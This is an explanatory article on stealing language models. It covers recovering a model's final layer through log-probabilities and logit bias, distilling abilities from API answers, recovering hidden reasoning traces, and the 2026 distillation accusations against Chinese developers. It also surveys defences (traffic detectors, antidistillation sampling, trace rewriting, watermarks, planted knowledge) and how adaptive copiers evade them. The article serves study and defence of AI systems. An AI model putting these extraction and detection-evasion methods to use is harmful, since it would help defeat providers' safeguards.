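In LLaMA 7B, $W$ contains 4,096 × 32,000 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. More importantly, $W$ only turns hidden vectors into scores. Someone who has only $W$ can't use it to answer questions, because they lack the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden vector.

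The method doesn't work on the next layer down. It works on $W$ because the last step is purely linear, which confines the outputs to mixtures of a few patterns. The earlier layers include nonlinear steps, which remove that constraint. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further, and no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. But an attacker does learn the model's width, which hints at its total size, and might use the layer in another attack.

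Researchers have recovered entire neural networks almost exactly, but only small ones whose units use ReLU, a rule that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network's output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope. An attacker who finds these points can work out the weights of the units responsible. Carlini and colleagues summarise the progress. In 2019, Milli and others showed how to copy a two-layer ReLU network nearly bit for bit if the attacker could see its slopes. Jagielski and others then estimated the slopes from ordinary queries by changing the input slightly and watching the output. Further work extended the attack to deeper networks.

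Production language models defeat these methods in several ways:

- Their inputs are words, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount.
- They use smoother rules than ReLU, so there may be no sharp change of slope to find.
- They contain other components, such as *attention*, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, that the attacks can't handle.
- They are many orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way.
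- Their APIs round the numbers they return.

These obstacles don't prove that recovery is impossible, and theorists have begun to study simpler cases. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm can recover hidden Markov models, a much older and simpler type of language model, and a broader class that includes them. It lists the isolated components that researchers had stolen from large language models by November 2024: prompts, the last layer, and the procedure for choosing tokens.

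### Whether hiding the scores is enough

Commercial APIs have changed since early 2024. By October 2025, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through awkward workarounds. Statements from 2026 are less specific. Zhou and colleagues describe hosted models in general as returning tokens and, optionally, log-probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Caliber* that production APIs expose log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, but they don't name the providers. A customer of a leading closed model can therefore count on text and, for some models, perhaps a few log-probabilities. It is unclear whether any large provider still offers both log-probabilities and adjustable bias, the combination that made the attack so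 cheap.

Removing log-probabilities makes a model harder to copy, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevents copying. Tramèr and colleagues tested small models that returned only the predicted category. They could still copy some types of model with more than 99% accuracy, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on one common type. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one without probabilities.

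For language models, logit bias matters more than log-probabilities. If an API returns only the chosen token and always chooses the most likely one, an attacker can raise the bias on another token until the model switches to it. If the switch happens at a bias of 5, that token's logit was 5 below the top token's. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed to 3.7 per logit, compared with a quarter of a query per logit when they could see log-probabilities.

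They also considered an API much stricter than they expected any provider to build. It returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only one adjustment, lowering a token's logit by 1. An attacker can still work out other tokens' probabilities. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6 and the attacker wants to find the probability of another token, which is 0.1. Lowering that token's logit by 1 reduces its probability, which raises the top token's probability to about 0.64. The attacker can calculate the 0.1 from the size of that rise. This method is less precise than the others, so an attacker may have to repeat queries.

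Finlayson and colleagues likewise call the removal of log-probabilities "theoretically insufficient", although it raises the price. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that finding its image costs about $500 with log-probabilities and $16,000 without. Only one person has to pay this, because once somebody has published the image, anyone can use it to recover further full outputs with far fewer queries.

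Removing logit bias would work, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Carlini and colleagues are a little more cautious, warning that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, might also leak logits if customers can adjust them freely.

Text alone also leaks some information about the weights, but slowly. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and a weight stored in two bytes has 16. Even a perfect method would therefore need about 400 billion tokens of answers to recover 405 billion weights exactly, unless the weights were highly redundant. There is no sign that anyone has such a method.

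Each restriction also limits honest customers, who use logit bias to block words, keep answers in a required format, and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of these uses and still stop the attack. Providers could instead allow log-probabilities or logit bias but not both in one request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Attacking the models in the table above would then cost between $40 and $80,000, which a rival company could easily afford if it had a use for the result.

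A provider could instead limit how many biased queries customers may send about the same prompt. To stop an attacker from spreading the queries over many accounts, it would have to pool all its users' records, which creates a privacy risk. Alternatively, it could change the model by adding a nonlinear layer at the end, which would destroy the pattern but slow the model down. Appending random numbers to the hidden vector takes less computation and makes the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

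A provider can also add noise to the scores themselves, and Wang and colleagues worked out how to control the effects. Mild noise mostly scrambles the scores of unlikely answers, while stronger noise starts to change which answer comes first. In their tests, a provider could choose how much accuracy to lose and get close to that amount, for example cutting Llama 3.1 8B's result on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 67% to about 54%. They intend this for accounts that the provider already suspects, so a wrongly suspected customer would get noticeably worse answers without being told.

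An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results, since 100 repetitions cut the typical error tenfold. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, so the attacker has to find different inputs that the model treats almost identically. Wang and colleagues proved how many queries with fresh noise it takes to recover the scores for one input to a given accuracy. Their proof does not cover copying a whole model, because an attacker can combine information from many inputs.

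Providers have another reason to hide scores, unrelated to protecting weights. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, features of an input that nobody had asked the model about. An application that passes on its model's scores might therefore reveal more about the input than the model's answer does.

If the weights are the only concern, though, removing log-probabilities isn't worth the loss to customers. Restricting logit bias provides most of the protection for the last layer, and customers need log-probabilities to notice when a provider has changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues even suggest that providers leave the leak open, because it builds trust and a competitor gains little from knowing a model's width. They accept that full scores also help people train imitations, but regard that as an existing threat.

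A research API of the kind Bucknall and Trager propose might reveal hidden vectors as well as scores, which could remove the unknown $G$. In the toy model, a researcher who knew that the first two hidden vectors were (1, 2) and (3, 1) could write token A's unknown row as $(a, b)$ and solve $a + 2b = 1$ and $3a + b = 3$. The solution is (1, 0), the true row. For LLaMA 7B, 4,096 independent hidden vectors and their logits would give the whole of $W$, apart from rounding errors. The same method works for any other linear step in the network if the researcher can read both its inputs and its outputs. A host that offers this access therefore has to limit how many raw internal numbers leave its machines, or run the researcher's code itself, as Shevlane suggested.

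## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A rival doesn't need a model's weights if it can train its own model to give equally good answers. The usual method is *distillation*, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces it to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner is interim head of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make faster, cheaper versions of Gemini, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The controversy is over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

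### Training on the teacher's text

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software. It would work in three stages:

1. Choose prompts. The company gathers thousands of faulty programs and attaches a request to fix each one.
2. Collect answers. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. It can run each repaired program and throw away those that still fail.
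3. Train the student. The student predicts each saved answer one token at a time, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable.

The last stage needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher, called a *loss*, which training tries to reduce. If the company has only the teacher's text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

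Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $q$ is the student's probability for that token. If the company can also see the probability $p$ that the teacher gave to every token $v$ in the vocabulary, it can use a more informative loss:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

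Suppose an answer begins "The customer was", and the teacher gives "angry" a probability of 0.67, "upset" 0.24 and "late" 0.09. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the teacher picks "angry", the text loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then pushes the student towards "angry", with no sign that "upset" was also a reasonable choice. The full loss is 0.90, and it reaches its minimum of 0.83 only when the student matches all three of the teacher's probabilities.

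If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, "angry" will turn up in about 67 answers out of 100, and the average text loss will approach 0.90 as well. As long as the API picks tokens according to the model's probabilities, the text eventually provides the same information, but it takes many more answers.

API customers usually have to use the text loss, because providers now return few log-probabilities or none. A few log-probabilities allow a partial version of the full loss. Even then, the student may split words into different tokens from the teacher, so that the two sets of probabilities can't be compared directly. A company that distils its own model has neither problem.

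### Using the teacher as an examiner

A teacher can also score the student's work. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the student writes four repairs for one program and the teacher gives them 3, 4, 5 and 8 out of ten. The average is 5, so training makes the repair that scored 8 more likely and those that scored 3 and 4 less likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's answers, and it may find a solution that the teacher wouldn't have written.

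A copier can also use the teacher's verdicts to train a *reward model*, a separate model that does the marking. If the teacher prefers answer $a^+$ to answer $a^-$, a common loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(a^+) - R(a^-)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. With scores of 2 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other, the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, it is 1.31. Once the reward model is good enough, the copier can mark as many attempts as it likes without paying the teacher or appearing in its host's logs. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGESTEALER*, trained imitations of several models acting as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The imitations reached up to 87% accuracy at comparing two answers.

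Both uses work better with a reasoning trace. Asked for 17 × 24, a teacher might reply only "408", which gives the student one number to predict and no hint of how to reach it. A trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them, shows the student a method it can apply to other numbers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes traces as much denser in information than final answers, and adds that they can reveal how a developer trained the model. Providers hide traces partly for this reason, but the paper reported in August 2026 that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through ordinary API access.

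### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges:

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
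| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding in multi-step tasks, and using and coordinating software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of fake accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

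Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average roughly 670 per account. A programmer's software could easily send that many requests in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also stop many honest customers. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges in total, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts. That would have cost them more, but a reseller that can create 20,000 fake accounts can presumably create more.

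Use per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused later in the year, made only about 270 requests per account over 20 days, or 13 a day, too few for any reasonable limit to catch. Limits on individual accounts therefore do little unless the host can tell which accounts belong together.

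Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the details of some Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations.

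By September, the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. It also accuses another Chinese developer, Zhipu, of using Claude to judge other models' outputs and clean up reasoning traces for training.

In one of the September accusations, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. These users allegedly got a competitor's model instead of the one they had chosen and had their private data sent to a company they had never dealt with.

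Anthropic also says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. If so, a developer can distil a model without querying it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that this is hard to prevent when the conversations came from legitimate users.

### OpenAI's memo and the White House's claim

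OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), the company said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past OpenAI's defences. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies.

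The memo made weaker claims about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said these groups used its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors through distillation, but ordinary heavy use might also fit that description. Google separately reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

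The White House made the most specific claim about a finished model. On 22 July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, released the previous week. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to avoid detection by switching between routes to American models. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this.

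Moonshot didn't respond to Johnson's request for comment before publication, but one of its employees, Randy Xian, answered on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also objected to the lack of evidence.

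Xian's sarcasm is partly fair, because nobody could train a model of K3's size (2.8 trillion parameters) from scratch in two weeks. But a developer might have time to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable's answers. The dates are also irrelevant to whether Moonshot distilled older Claude models.

Anthropic's September report supports the general charge that Moonshot distilled Claude much better than it supports Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, but the forwarded requests it describes went mostly to its Opus models. The attempt to distill Fable that it describes in detail was by Zhipu, which Anthropic says gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

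China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the American threats of sanctions had no factual or legal basis and were a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The claim that distillation is widespread is a reason not to punish Chinese companies, but it doesn't support the denial.

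The statement from China's Ministry of Commerce also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The start-ups were worried about their own competitiveness, and they would have that worry whether or not Moonshot was innocent. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry rejected further American accusations on 9 September and called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter that the United States was politicising.

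### Evidence from outside the companies

The public can't check most of these claims. Only Anthropic has the logs behind its counts, and it identified each company from request details that outsiders can't examine. It inferred what the accused companies did with the answers from the content and timing of their prompts. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations being believed, since it uses them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that the accusing companies might have gone public when they did to build the case for these limits.

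Even so, three competing American companies reported similar activity within two weeks, which makes it less likely that any one of them invented or badly misread it. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, though she relies largely on the same three reports.

Kimi K3's answers provide some independent evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed them and found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But such text is common on the internet, so Moonshot could have collected some of it by accident.

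If Anthropic is right that Moonshot forwarded requests, another possible explanation is that some people who thought they were questioning Kimi were talking to Claude. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and anyone who runs K3 from those weights can rule this explanation out.

### How much a student owes its teacher

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Toner accepts that distillation probably helps, but thinks it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies keep up, because their engineers also make real innovations. She describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip some phases of development. Developers still have to do the rest of the work, including designing the model, obtaining processors and running the training.

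The size of the alleged campaigns is consistent with either view. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, sixteen million exchanges would amount to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of a ten-trillion-token collection used to train a model from scratch. But 32 billion tokens would be plenty for fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets. DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, which could still matter if it consisted of unusually good reasoning or marks.

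K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, including programming, according to The Insider, which suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate. A model trained only to predict Opus's answers would be unlikely to surpass Opus. Moonshot might have done so by discarding bad answers, training on answers from several models or using reinforcement learning, but each of these takes skill. But benchmarks may overstate a distilled model's abilities. In an earlier memo reported by ASIS International, Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

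A controlled experiment would be more informative. A laboratory could train two copies of the same student, one on the teacher's answers and one on the best data available elsewhere, and compare them. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. This shows that such gains are possible, but not how much Moonshot or Alibaba gained. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain, and that it probably varies with the ability copied and the student's design.

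### What distillation doesn't transfer

Toner points out that a distiller, unlike someone who steals the weights, doesn't get the whole model. The distiller still has to build a student, which learns only from the answers collected. The distiller doesn't get the teacher's architecture or training methods, beyond any clues in those answers. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the distiller has to start collecting answers again, as MiniMax apparently did.

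Copying a teacher's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, so a student can't learn them the way it learns the model's own habits. The teacher may also have been trained to refuse certain requests, but those refusals appear in the data only if the distiller makes such requests and keeps the replies, which a distiller who wants good code has no reason to do.

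Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one subject to another. If this is correct, a host can't protect a dangerous ability just by refusing questions about it. But the only evidence for the claim is Anthropic's own account. The distilled model's developer can also add safeguards, though they may not last if the developer then publishes the weights.

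### Whether the accusers did the same

American developers trained their models largely on material that other people wrote, mostly without asking or paying. Several lawsuits over this are ongoing. After the February accusations, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Critics of the word "theft" also point out that the outputs may have no owner. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and lawyers cited by TechInformed think that a developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers. If so, its complaint against a distiller is mainly breach of contract.

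Just Security answers that the cases differ. The Chinese companies allegedly used tens of thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban, while copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts. It also argues that the US government has a reason to act whether or not the developers are innocent, because the copied abilities could reach China's military.

The point about fake accounts is good because fraud is worse than reading a public web page. The rest of the contrast is less clear. Just Security itself accepts that American developers often collected web data in ways that may have broken the sites' terms of service, which is close to what they now accuse others of doing. The military argument is a reason for the government to act, but it would apply equally if the accused companies had paid for every answer and broken no rules.

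American developers have also learned from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude.

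## Detecting and blocking unauthorised copying

A host can't stop customers from saving its model's answers, but it can make copying harder. It can look for copiers in its traffic, change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or mark the answers so that it can recognise such a model later. Contracts and laws also threaten copiers with punishment.

### Finding copiers in the traffic

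A request to explain a heart condition could come from a nurse or from a program collecting answers to train a student model. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, note that copiers often take questions from encyclopedia text, public question sets or lists of medical topics, so each question looks ordinary. But thousands of these questions together differ from the usual mix, so a host has to judge a *window* of traffic, meaning a batch of questions from one account, several accounts or the whole service.

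Their detector works in three steps:

1. A small language model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The detector compares 1,500 incoming questions with batches of past questions that the host believes to be honest, and gives the window a score.
3. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than 95% of the scores it gets from comparing honest batches with each other. The host needs no examples of copying to set this threshold.

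The score is the average similarity among the new questions, plus the average among the past ones, minus twice the average between the two groups:

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{new}} + \bar{k}_{\text{past}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1 and questions from honest users have an average similarity of 0.2. A window of these questions then scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. A copier who asks only about medicine might send questions with an average similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.15 to past traffic. That window scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

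The researchers tested 14 combinations of copiers' questions and honest traffic. The detector caught every window that came entirely from a copier and raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the questions came from a copier, but only 59.0% when a twentieth did.

Detection falls because questions from honest users dilute the score, which shrinks with the square of the copier's share. A copier who supplies a twentieth of the questions in a window produces only 1/400 of the full score. In the example, the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.00125, which is easy to mistake for chance variation. Larger windows reduce that variation. In a smaller test at the same share, detection rose from 1.2% with 100 questions per window to 74.4% with 1,500.

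That window is long for a copier who sends requests slowly. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi made about 270 requests each, so each would fill less than a fifth of it. If the host combined accounts to fill the window without knowing which ones belonged to the copier, it would mix the copier's requests with everyone else's.

The detector also depends on records of past traffic that are free of copiers' questions. When such questions made up 5% of the reference collection, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. A host that has overlooked a long copying campaign may already have contaminated records. Honest researchers could also set off the alarm, because testing a model on a public benchmark means sending thousands of similar questions, sometimes from the same collections that copiers use.

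False alarms are a bigger problem than the percentages suggest, because copiers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 99% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it flags 99 of the 100 copiers and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest customers. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a copier is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

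or about 1 in 100. If the host banned every flagged account, it would lose about 100 honest customers for each copier it stopped.

A lower false-alarm rate helps but is not enough on its own. At 0.3%, a detector that caught every copier would still flag about 3,000 honest accounts along with the 100 copiers. A second check would help more. If it had the same 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated, about 98 copiers and 100 honest accounts would be flagged by both. The host could then look for other evidence, such as shared payment details, before banning anyone.

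### Changing the answers

A host that can't tell who is copying its model can give everyone answers that are harder to train a copy on. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for some models by summarising the reasoning trace. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) points out that a summary can introduce errors or hide an important step. This makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's reasoning.

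*Antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and others proposed in 2025, changes how the host's model (the teacher) chooses each token. The host uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's model (the student) to estimate which tokens would most damage the student's training, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them.

In the earlier example, the teacher continues "The customer was" with "angry" at a probability of 0.67, "upset" at 0.24 and "late" at 0.09. If the host decides that "late" would mislead a student and multiplies its probability by four, then rescales all three to sum to 1, they become about 0.53, 0.19 and 0.28. The poor choice then appears about three times as often, for honest customers as well as for the student.

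Libon and colleagues report the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Within the range of settings that kept the teacher reasonably useful, the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few providers would accept such a drop in the teacher's accuracy, since customers pay for correct answers. Hartman and colleagues add that the altered traces often contain nonsensical words and repeated passages, which annoy honest readers and help copiers find and discard the damaged text.

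Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, edit the teacher model's reasoning traces after it generates them, without changing the model itself. A second model rewrites each trace so that it still makes sense and reaches the same answer, but a student model trained on it learns poorly. To find an instruction for the rewriter, they had a language model propose several, trained stand-in students on the rewritten traces, and used the scores to propose better instructions.

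In their tests, this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20% on two sets of maths problems. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A leading provider is unlikely to get the same benefit, because it has no stronger model to correct its best one.

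Rewriting every trace also takes extra computation, and a trace that misleads a student model may mislead people who read it to learn the method. The final answers remain correct, so a copier can still train on them.

TARS, a method from Hartman and colleagues, is meant to do damage that is less visible. It deletes a few influential sentences from a finished trace, starting with those that plan the work, express doubt or check for errors, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". It keeps the calculations and the final answer. Hartman and colleagues report that this consistently hindered students across several models and benchmarks. However, readers lose the expressions of doubt and the error checks, which may be what someone checking the model's work most wants to see.

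*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not change any individual customer's answers. A language model picks tokens partly at random, normally using fresh random numbers for each request. Under this method, the numbers depend on the topic of the question and on how many questions the account has already asked about that topic.

If 50 accounts each ask their third question about percentages, the model uses the same random numbers for all 50 answers, so similar questions produce similar answers. A customer with one account never sees this repetition, because their fourth question uses different numbers from their third. A copier who controls all 50 accounts pays for 50 answers but gets little more variety than from one.

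Diao and colleagues prove a version of this for the simplest case, in which the model takes no prompt. With $K$ accounts making $T$ requests each, the expected gap between a student's error on its training data and on new examples normally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With shared random numbers it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, because the extra accounts add nothing. For 50 accounts, sharing the random numbers makes the gap about seven times as large. When customers ask real questions, the protection weakens as the copier covers more topics.

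The tests with language models show a more modest effect. The students learned from answers by Qwen3.5, a large open model:

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, school maths | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, programming | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

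The first student still made about two-thirds of its normal gain. The test also favoured the defence, because the copier sent ten paraphrases of each question. A copier who asked ten different questions would probably lose less.

### Marking answers and laying false trails

A host that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a student model picks up during training. Ma and colleagues use their rewriter to insert an arbitrary association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the traces. The host can later give a suspect model the trigger and check for the response.

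With five test questions, this method identified a marked Llama 3.1 8B student in all 100 trials and raised no false alarms on an unmarked one. A smaller Llama student was harder to identify: the method found the mark 55% of the time with five questions and 99% of the time with 20. Ma and colleagues also tested an older watermark that replaces words with synonyms. With five questions, it identified 94% of marked students but also wrongly flagged 76% of unmarked ones, so a positive result would be of little use as evidence.

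A reliable watermark might have helped settle the argument over whether Moonshot distilled Claude to build Kimi K3. But finding the watermark would show only that K3 had learned from Claude's text, not how Moonshot got that text. To convince outsiders, Anthropic would probably also have to reveal the trigger, and other copiers could then remove it from their data.

Planted knowledge exploits copying software that picks out names and topics from each answer and asks about those next. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) give each request a suspicion score based on its length, its wording and how long the session has lasted. Once the score is high enough, the host adds to its answers a sentence mentioning a true but useless topic, such as the ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

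Dai and Dong's defence scores users for suspected copying and adds digressions to the answers that high-scoring users receive. When a copier's software asks about the topic of a digression, the answer leads it to more such topics. Dai and Dong created 1,500 topics in each of two fields, medicine and finance, and linked every topic to three others. Across medical, financial and legal tests, copies agreed with the original model 6.2% less often on average, a small effect, but accuracy for honest users didn't suffer. Words such as "explain" and "define" raise the suspicion score, so a medical student revising for an exam might also start to receive odd digressions.

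Anthropic seems to have tried a related trick. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, which revealed that its API secretly added descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions in some sessions. Training a model on records of those sessions might teach it about tools that don't exist.

### When the copier adapts

Designers usually test a defence against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the answers. A real copier can inspect the data, notice that something is wrong and try again. Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence works requires specifying three things about the copier: how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the API it can use.

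They demonstrated this with antidistillation sampling, using the same models and 5,231 maths problems as the original tests. Cleaning up the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy and required no extra requests. Asking again when an answer was wrong recovered more, and at the milder settings an average of two requests per question was enough to recover nearly all of it. An optional API feature that some providers offer and others have removed weakened the defence further. The same defence reduced the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on what the copier could do.

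If a defence makes the hosted model wrong more often, a copier can ask again. Limiting everyone's requests is a poor way to prevent this, because honest customers also have to ask again. The host must therefore allow them extra requests, and a copier can use the same allowance.

The other defences have faced very different tests:

| Defence | How the copier adapted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector (Liu and colleagues) | Chose questions that looked more like honest traffic | When a twentieth of traffic came from the copier, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67% |
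| Antidistillation sampling (Libon and colleagues) | Cleaned up answers, asked again, used another API feature | The student recovered most or nearly all of its lost accuracy |
| Trace rewriting (Ma and colleagues) | Paraphrased the traces, or gave more weight to informative steps | The student did even worse |
| Shared randomness (Diao and colleagues) | No adaptive copier; they tested only mistakes in grouping questions by topic | The defence still reduced the student's gains |
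| Watermark (Ma and colleagues) | Filtered or paraphrased the traces, or used a tool for removing watermarks | The host could still find the mark, and the student did worse |
| Planted knowledge (Dai and Dong) | Split questions between sessions, or ignored earlier answers when choosing new ones | The defence was less effective |

Trace rewriting performs best. Libon and colleagues include it among the defences tested only against a passive copier, which is a little unfair because its designers also tested it against active attacks. But they chose those attacks themselves, and they tested only student models that learn by predicting the teacher's text. A copier could also use the teacher to grade a student's outputs, and rewriting traces does not prevent this.

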